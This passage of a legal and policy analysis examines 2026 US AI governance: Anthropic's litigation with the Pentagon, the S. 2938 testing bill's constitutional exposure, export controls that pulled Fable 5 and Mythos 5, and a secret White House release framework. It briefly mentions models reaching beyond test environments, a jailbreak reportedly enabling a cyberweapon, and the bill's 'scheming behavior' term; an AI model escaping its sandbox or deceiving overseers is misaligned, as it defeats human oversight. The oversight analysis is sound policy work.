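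Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a fair process and misused section 3252. Hegseth also had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. The officials' conduct undermined their case. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and the government was still discussing ways to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

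The second designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend it during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing in wartime. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim and found it reasonable to fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"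 as a supply chain risk, as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The two rulings reach opposite conclusions about retaliation, but both can be in effect because they concern separate designations. After September, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling still blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case. That forecast is weakly supported because it relies on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

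### How much a company can lose

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, if spread evenly over two years. That is about 0.7 percent of the company's annualized revenue in February 2026 and less than a third of a year's minimum fine under S. 2938. Total federal sales were probably higher, because civilian agencies also used Claude and some customers got it through cloud platforms or other contractors' products. Those sales would have had to reach 2.6 percent of revenue to equal a year's minimum fine. Even then, the fine would cost Anthropic more than losing the sales, because losing a customer also saves the cost of serving it.

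Anthropic's estimate of its potential losses was much larger. It told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the government's measures could cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would equal about five and a half years of minimum fines. But the estimate assumed that the ban and the boycott would both take full effect, and a testing condition would include nothing like the boycott. Anthropic also had good reason to give the court a high figure.

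Some of the damage came from companies that Hegseth's order didn't cover. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that Anthropic later warned investors about this kind of harm, although such warnings are routine in a prospectus. An agency that merely declined to buy an untested model would probably cause much less alarm.

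The balance is different for other companies. If federal agencies stopped buying from them, a startup that sells only to federal hospitals could lose its whole business, while a laboratory with no federal customers would lose nothing.

### Leverage in both directions

Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule was a contract condition meant to make developers give up safety limits. The government could use the same purchasing power to impose more safeguards by requiring CAISI tests. GSA's AI clause already gives agencies some rights to check the models they buy. The government could ask a company both to submit to tests and to remove its own restrictions. A new administration could drop the testing condition without going to Congress.

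The dispute also shows that a developer can refuse a contract condition. Anthropic kept its two limits and continued to sell Claude to the public, while OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. If the Pentagon had instead required a safety test, it would have gained a supplier willing to take the test, but the public would still have been using a model whose developer had refused it.

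A developer can more easily refuse testing when the government badly wants its product. According to news reports cited in the California case, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos in April, within two months of Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology. An agency might waive a testing condition rather than go without the best model available.

A statute would not necessarily prevent abuse of this kind. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the September ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Under S. 2938, an administration that disliked a developer could request enormous amounts of material and seek fines, with no maximum, for each day the developer failed to provide all of it.

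According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defense bill pending in Congress in July would have prohibited the Pentagon from designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. Congress could also limit the penalties in S. 2938 by capping the fine, requiring proof of intent for the largest penalties, and giving developers ten days to correct a failure, as federal contractors usually get.

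## Constitutional and statutory limits

A developer facing fines of $1 million a day under S. 2938 would probably sue before paying. The bill is most vulnerable on procedural grounds, because DOE could demand a company's model weights and the fines would start before a judge reviewed the demand. The bill looks fairly safe from a free speech challenge, though scholars have written more about that issue. Conditions in federal contracts raise fewer constitutional problems, but the president needs authority from Congress to impose them, and several courts have recently read that authority narrowly.

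### Whether a model is speech

Programmers have argued since the 1990s that the First Amendment protects code as speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required a license. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. It expressed no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it, so the opinion is influential but not binding precedent.

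Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, which programmers read much as musicians read a score. The court did not strike down the license requirement, but sent the case back for review under "intermediate scrutiny", which allows a rule to restrict speech if it serves an important government interest and the harms it addresses are real rather than conjectural.

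A February 2026 ruling gave programmers less protection. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey had made it a crime to send them to unlicensed residents. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. To claim protection, a company must show that the law burdens a use of code that communicates ideas. Conduct does not become speech just because it can teach someone something. The company has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In September, the Court told New Jersey to respond, a step that requires the interest of only one justice, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026).

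Model weights resemble object code more than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that even a skilled engineer can't read them and their main use is to tell a machine what to do. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree about weights but expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers write them in ordinary programming languages and discuss them. The argument against protecting weights seems right for most releases, but it is weaker when a university group publishes weights for other researchers to study, since that use does communicate something.

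A chatbot is a harder case because people read what it writes. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that a developer's choices about training data and guardrails are editorial choices like a newspaper's. Rozenshtein agrees in part, conceding that the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game just because its object code isn't speech, and that a ban on using a model might violate its users' rights in the same way. A developer challenging S. 2938 should therefore focus on its users' access to the chatbot rather than on the weights.

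### The ban on release as a prior restraint

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, and courts presume it is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts are somewhat more lenient toward licensing systems. Mark and Scher explain that a licensing requirement for speech can be constitutional if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government has to justify a refusal.

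S. 2938 is milder than the approval requirement they were analyzing. DOE couldn't refuse a release because of anything the model wrote, and the compute threshold counts operations regardless of subject matter. A court would therefore probably call the ban content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. Preventing attacks on power grids or the spread of biological weapons is an important government interest, and government testers have already documented models' hacking abilities.

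The best argument against the ban is that testing has no deadline. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), the Supreme Court struck down a licensing scheme for sexually oriented businesses partly because city inspectors had to approve the premises first, with no time limit. If "participate" in S. 2938 means completing the tests, DOE could similarly hold back a chatbot indefinitely. The government would correctly reply that a content-neutral rule doesn't need all the safeguards of a censorship system, but courts still dislike giving officials unlimited time. A fixed testing period would remove most of the problem.

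A later law that required models to pass the tests would face a tougher challenge. Failing a model for writing nerve agent instructions means judging the content of its output, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think such a law could survive, and rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). There, the Supreme Court let Congress forbid even training in law and peaceful negotiation for designated terrorist groups, without proof of an imminent attack. They expect the comparison to work better for biological weapons than for loss of control, which a judge might find too speculative.

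Their optimism warrants some caution. Scher works at MIRI, which supports S. 2938, and the publisher calls the analysis "a starting point for future work" in a note to a later version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*. No court has yet ruled on a federal testing mandate for AI.

The developer could also object that the bill compels it to speak, since it must give DOE detailed information about its training. xAI is making a similar argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A judge refused to block the law in March 2026, but LawAI, a legal research group, reports that he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech grounds. The objection is weaker against S. 2938 because the developer gives the information to DOE for testing and doesn't have to tell the public anything.

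### Trade secrets and the Takings Clause

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling them, and it had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. The law let the EPA use this data to judge competitors' applications and disclose much of it to the public.

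The outcome depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Before October 1972, the law did not specify how EPA could use the data, so Monsanto had no right to expect secrecy. From then until September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed their protection, so violating that guarantee could be a taking. After that, the law specified how EPA could use and disclose new data. Monsanto knew the rule when it submitted data in exchange for permission to sell, so it had no claim.

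S. 2938 doesn't guarantee secrecy, so a developer that gave DOE its weights would seem to be in Monsanto's position after 1978. The developer would answer that Monsanto got a registration in exchange for its data, while S. 2938 offers only permission to do what the developer could already do. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a program that required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government. The Court held that selling raisins isn't a special benefit that the government can offer in exchange for property, and distinguished raisins from hazardous pesticides.

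The appeals court in Washington applied *Horne* in 2023 to Valancourt Books, a publisher that the Copyright Office had told to deposit copies of its books or pay fines. According to inversecondemnation (2023), a blog on property law, the court found a taking because the owners received no additional benefit for the books they gave up. S. 2938 also requires an owner to hand something over or pay. But a laboratory that sends DOE a copy of its weights keeps the originals and can still sell access, whereas Valancourt had to give up physical books. The laboratory suffers a serious loss only if DOE leaks or shares the weights.

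Even a good takings claim would rarely stop the testing. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court reversed an order blocking the challenged law because the company could sue the government for payment instead. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) finds only one case in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients and provided no way to claim compensation.

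The government could still owe an enormous sum if weights leaked, because trade secrecy is often their only legal protection. Musser advises legislators to create an arbitration process for valuing secrets and to specify what officials may disclose. He also notes that declining to promise secrecy would protect the government against some claims. That would be unwise for weights, because Congress has good security reasons to promise secrecy, and the promise creates no liability if DOE keeps it.

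### Demands that no judge has reviewed

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches also protects business records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a city ordinance that made them show their guest registers to police on demand or face up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance 5–4 because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. A subpoena that the hotel could contest would have been enough, without a warrant.

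DOE's requests have the same defect. The fine would cover every day since a developer's refusal, so the developer would reach a judge only after the penalty had begun to grow. The government could point out that the developer would pay nothing until a court imposed the fine, whereas police could arrest a hotel owner on the spot. But the growing fine would still pressure the developer to comply, and the Supreme Court objected to that kind of pressure in *Ex parte Young* (1908), when it held that a state couldn't set penalties so high that railroads would be afraid to test its rates in court.

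An exception requires fewer safeguards when inspectors search businesses in "closely regulated" industries. In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. AI has no comparable history of regulation.

This looks like the most serious constitutional problem in S. 2938, but it is easy to fix. Congress could have DOE use subpoenas and suspend the fines while a company contests a subpoena in good faith. A court might read that suspension into the existing text to avoid striking it down.

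### Vague terms and excessive fines

A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it forbids, or if it has so few standards that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. The bill's term "scheming behavior" requires deception, and people could dispute whether a program deceives anyone. A vagueness challenge to the term would probably fail, however, because the bill doesn't fine developers for their models' scheming behavior.

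The compute threshold is also safe because it isn't vague. Krause explains that a law is vague when nobody can say what fact must be proved, not merely when that fact is hard to prove. Whether training took more than 10^26 operations is a clear question, even if answering it takes accounting and engineering expertise. The words at risk are those that determine who owes money, particularly "participate", "owns" and "substantially modifies". A startup fined for lightly fine-tuning an open model would have a reasonable complaint, though a court would more likely cancel the fine than strike down the Act.

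That startup could also invoke the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government sought to keep all of the $357,144 in lawful cash that a man had failed to report when he tried to fly out of the country. The Supreme Court held that the forfeiture was grossly disproportional to the offense. The minimum fine for a month of violations under S. 2938 would be about $30 million, which looks similarly excessive for a company that spent $4,000 on fine-tuning and never received a request from DOE. A court would have little sympathy for a large laboratory that had hidden a frontier model. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the ban protects corporations.

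### Why the rule for changing the threshold is valid

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a "legislative veto", a provision that allowed either chamber of Congress alone to reverse immigration officials' decisions to let someone stay in the country. The House had used it against Jagdish Chadha by passing a resolution. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by making law, so both chambers must pass the same text and send it to the president.

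S. 2938 avoids the legislative veto problem in *INS v. Chadha* because the Secretary of Energy's new definition of an advanced system has no effect until a joint resolution approving it "is enacted into law". The bill would have a problem under *Chadha* if the definition took effect automatically and one chamber could cancel it.

### What the president may require of contractors

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act, is the obvious legal basis for a testing condition imposed by executive order. It lets the president set federal purchasing policies to give the government an "economical and efficient" system, and any condition has to serve that purpose.

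*AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979) is the leading case for a broad reading of the president's power over federal contracts. President Carter had asked companies to limit wage and price increases voluntarily, then ordered agencies to deny large contracts to companies that didn't comply. Labor unions sued. The full D.C. Circuit upheld the order because lower prices among contractors would probably save the government money. The court required a "sufficiently close nexus" between a contract condition and economy or efficiency, and warned that it wasn't giving the president a blank check.

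Later courts took the warning more seriously. In 2021, President Biden required federal contractors' employees to get vaccinated against COVID-19, on the theory that healthier workers would miss fewer days and finish government work on time. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit found that he had probably exceeded his authority under the Procurement Act. It reasoned that the president could manage how agencies buy things but needed clearer permission from Congress to impose a health rule on such a large part of the workforce. The court limited its order to the states and trade association that had sued. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits also ruled against the mandate. The Ninth upheld it, then withdrew that decision after Biden ended the mandate.

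Under either reading, the president could probably require CAISI to test a model before an agency buys it. A model that leaks data or invents figures wastes public money, and agencies have always inspected what they buy. The vaccine rulings would matter if the order required a vendor to submit *every* frontier model it releases, including ones that no agency wants. The government could argue that a vendor's models share training methods and flaws, or that a company responsible for a public disaster is an unreliable supplier. Those arguments resemble the one about sick days, and they might persuade judges who follow *Kahn*, but probably not the Eleventh Circuit.

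Procurement law allows agencies to include restrictive terms only to the extent that their needs or another law requires, so a vendor could protest a testing requirement that had little to do with the purchase. The president also has powers outside procurement. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the legal grounds as "novel and uncertain".

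### Conditions on speech outside the contract

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government generally may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even when nobody is entitled to the benefit.

*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) applied the doctrine to groups that received federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad. Congress required them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared this would alienate the people they were trying to help. The Supreme Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the program.

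The same distinction applies to AI contracts. An agency can ask for a chatbot that gives its employees politically neutral answers, because it is choosing a product. If it refused to buy from any company whose *public* chatbot expressed opinions it disliked, it would be using its contracts to control speech elsewhere. Requiring a safety test of the model an agency buys is easy to defend. A condition that also barred the vendor from releasing other chatbots until CAISI had tested them would raise the prior-restraint question again, though a content-neutral test with a deadline would have a good chance of being upheld.

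### One demand for weights under both routes

The laboratory with the 500-billion-parameter model might refuse to give the government the model's weights because it fears a leak, and offer testers API access instead.

Suppose DOE requests a laboratory's model weights under S. 2938 on 1 March and the laboratory sues the same day. Its first argument, that DOE doesn't need the weights to carry out the program, will probably fail because testers can learn much more from the weights than from the model's answers. Its argument under *Patel* is stronger, but would win only a hearing and perhaps a pause in the fines, and DOE could respond with a subpoena. The takings claim is premature while DOE keeps the weights secret, and would at best lead to compensation. The free-speech claim against the handover is weak because giving testers a confidential copy doesn't stop anyone from speaking. A challenge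 to the ban on releasing the laboratory's chatbot would be stronger. If the case takes 60 days and the laboratory loses on every point, it owes at least $60 million and still has to choose between handing over the weights and staying off the market.

GSA could make CAISI's access to a model's weights a condition of buying the model. The laboratory could decline, lose the sale and still release its chatbot without delay or penalty. If it wants the contract, it could protest that the demand is unnecessarily restrictive because API access would meet the agency's needs. A challenge under the Procurement Act would probably fail, because the weights are part of the product that GSA is buying. The challenge would be much stronger if GSA also demanded the weights of the laboratory's unreleased models.

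*Patel* is little help to a laboratory that agrees to an inspection to win a contract. The takings claim is also weaker than under S. 2938, because federal business is plainly a benefit that the laboratory can turn down, which makes the exchange look more like Monsanto's. A laboratory that already has a contract is in a better position, because GSA would normally need its consent to add such a demand. The laboratory could also criticize the demand publicly. The California ruling for Anthropic showed that the government risks a retaliation claim if it responds by trying to drive the laboratory out of other business.

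### A contract condition written by Congress

Congress could settle the dispute over presidential authority by putting the testing condition in a statute. It set a precedent for broad purchasing conditions in section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even if they use it only in work unrelated to the government. A similar law could require vendors to submit all their frontier models to CAISI, and courts would not need to decide whether the Procurement Act allowed the requirement.

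The First Amendment would still apply to a statute that used federal contracts to delay a vendor's public chatbot. In *Alliance for Open Society*, the Supreme Court struck down a funding condition that Congress itself had written, and a vendor could make the same objection to this statute. Congress would still need to give the testers a deadline and keep them from judging the chatbot's opinions.

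## Federal testing and model restrictions without a new statute

By December 2026, the executive branch was reviewing unreleased models and had forced one company to withdraw two of them, without S. 2938 or a testing condition in any contract. If Congress passed the bill, it would add to an existing federal system, much of which is secret.

### Whether the president can compel testing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organizations. Britain's AISI found that Mythos could run a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take people about 20 hours. The New York Times then reported that the administration was considering a "review system" that would give the government first access to such models.

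In May, Ball and Frazier examined whether the president could make that review compulsory. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would probably reject stretching either statute that far. They considered the Defense Production Act at greater length. Congress passed it in 1950 to let the government obtain strategic goods in an emergency.

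Title I of that act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize defense contracts. Title III funds the production of critical materials through loan guarantees and grants. Neither covers handing over a product for inspection. Title VII comes closest, because it lets the government gather information from companies, including by inspecting their books, records and property. Ball and Frazier argue that this power exists to help administer the rest of the act, for example by finding weak points in military supply chains, and that it doesn't cover compulsory disclosure of a model.

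President Biden had read the act more broadly. His executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on it to make frontier developers share their safety test results with the government, and used the same 10^26 threshold that S. 2938 later adopted. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that he called the reporting requirement one of Biden's most "radical practices".

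The 2023 order is a fairly weak precedent for compulsory testing. No court ruled on whether the Defense Production Act allowed it, and it required companies to report on tests they had run themselves. An order to submit a model and wait for the government to test it would go much further. Ball and Frazier are probably right that the Defense Production Act can't support a permanent review of every frontier model, though a court might uphold a single demand for information about a model with obvious military uses.

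### The June executive order

The administration chose a voluntary program. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' hacking ability. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

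A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government also helps choose those partners, which can use the model to make critical infrastructure more secure. Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the cut as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

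The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. If a developer planned to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

Under Section 3(c), the order does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order doesn't cite a particular statute, which is normal for a program that companies can decline. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary program will miss risks if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. The benchmark also measures only hacking, so it leaves out biological weapons, scheming and most of the other dangers in S. 2938.

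Even so, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order builds "scaffolding" for a mandatory system by giving the government a way to measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The center considers this a stronger basis than Biden's order. That may be true, but nobody outside the program can check how good a classified benchmark is.

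### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger tool. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, this came three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos but intended for general use. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein (2026) describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

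Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require licenses for sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Under its regulations, the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public rulemaking. The regulations also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Officials had used "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein they had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

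Harvard Law Review analyzed several weak points in the theory after Bloomberg published the letter. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but its restriction applied to all foreign nationals and it didn't identify any military-intelligence use. A more fundamental problem is that Fable's users receive answers and never see the weights or code. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release of it, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such use.

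Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to copy much of a model's ability, so access might amount to handing over the technology. But the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an engineer can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. Rozenshtein suggested instead that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if someone needed it to build a cyberweapon. That avoids the argument about access because the user plainly receives the answer, but the letter restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers.

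A Biden-era rule might have provided a firmer legal basis by putting model weights on the list of controlled technology, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, so export controls were a last resort. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

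The restriction lasted 19 days. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The company Legion Legaltech had sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models' answers were informational materials that the government couldn't restrict. The end of the restriction made a ruling less likely, because courts generally don't decide disputes that are already over.

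Export controls are an awkward substitute for a testing law. Commerce's letter cut off American users only because Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities. A company that verified nationality could have kept selling to Americans. The regulations also exempt widely disseminated software, so they might not apply at all to a developer that had already published its weights.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

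The government then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June the company released it only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Twelve days later, on 8 July, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release, according to the Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

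The administration finished the voluntary framework on 1 August and met with companies three days later to explain it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Startups that weren't invited therefore can't read rules that may later apply to them.

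Two groups tried to make the framework public. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the program. On 9 September, a coalition asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Allen also reports that the framework covers models whose developers don't publish their code, which would leave out open-source models.

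The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner's open questions included which models it covered and whether participants could still share models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI has tested many American models, so a restriction on sharing could remove one of the few outside checks on them.

A columnist for Semafor partly defended the administration. He agreed that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence and that nobody would accept secret tests for cars or medicines. But he thought there was little to hide yet, because AI testing is at about the stage aviation had reached in the 1920s. That immaturity could explain a thin framework, but it is a poor reason to keep the framework secret, since outside researchers could help improve the tests if they could read them.

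### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement that Trump posted on social media. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

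The accord calls for four layers of oversight at each company. Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models don't hack into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that those controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

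The accord goes further than S. 2938 in one respect, because its controls apply during training, whereas the bill's main prohibition applies only to deployment. But the outside auditor reports to the company's board, not to a government tester, and mainly judges the company's controls. The hacking provision followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that models had reached beyond their test environments.

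The accord is also purely voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety.

A White House task force formally adopted its charter in October (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It met the companies on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines. The companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies face no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal (2026), in *Trump's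 AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

### Why critics call this licensing

No federal law requires a license to release an AI model, and the June order explicitly says it does not create such a requirement. Critics argue that companies still cannot safely refuse a government request. Anthropic lost its two best models overnight, reportedly for refusing one, and the critics expect the next developer to treat such requests as mandatory.

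The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together they amount to one. The administration sets the standards a model must meet, helps decide who gets early access and clears the public release. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reaches the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). It had argued when Trump signed the June order that the program was really "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and saw the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

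The evidence for the argument is strong for June and July 2026 and weaker after that. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and it then waited for clearance. But the strong evidence comes from two cases in one month, before the framework existed, and outsiders can't see what companies must do under the framework or what happens to one that declines. Later reviews may have been quick and cooperative. The broader political agreement is also slightly less impressive than it looks, because Conner wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the October analysis in Lawfare.

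Many critics worry most about favoritism. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but imagines an administration secretly giving one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model and denying it to the other. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June letter was partly a continuation of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by publicly celebrating the restriction. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. But OpenAI also had to delay a model, and there is no evidence that the donation affected either decision.

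### The case for flexibility and speed

The administration presents its approach as a way to manage new dangers without slowing the industry. The June order attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation", and promises to work with companies so that "the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

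Speed is the strongest part of this case. Commerce acted three days after Fable's launch, while S. 2938 would give DOE 90 days just to set up its program. If a tester finds that a model already on the market can help disable a power grid, the government needs to act within hours, and S. 2938 has no provision for acting that quickly.

The NSA can also adjust to technical progress more easily than DOE because it designates models by their hacking ability. A small, efficient model could qualify even if its training took far fewer than 10^26 operations, whereas DOE would need an act of Congress to cover it.

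These advantages justify giving an agency emergency powers and some discretion, but the agency doesn't need to keep its general rules secret or make a company guess which law a request is based on. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if third-party tests showed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The confidential letter, sent on a Friday evening, didn't offer that protection.

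### How S. 2938 compares

The bill's main criterion is public, so any developer can estimate its training compute and learn whether the law applies, but it has to ask about the NSA's threshold because that is classified. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* sensibly proposes keeping some technical detail classified but publishing the categories of capability that count, the standard of evidence and the process for designating a model. S. 2938 would do only part of this, because it doesn't require DOE to publish its methods either.

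The bill would also give a developer much more warning. The developer would know before a training run that it would have to take part in the program, even if DOE's requests for materials came late. Anthropic got a few hours' notice, after it had launched Fable and customers had begun using it.

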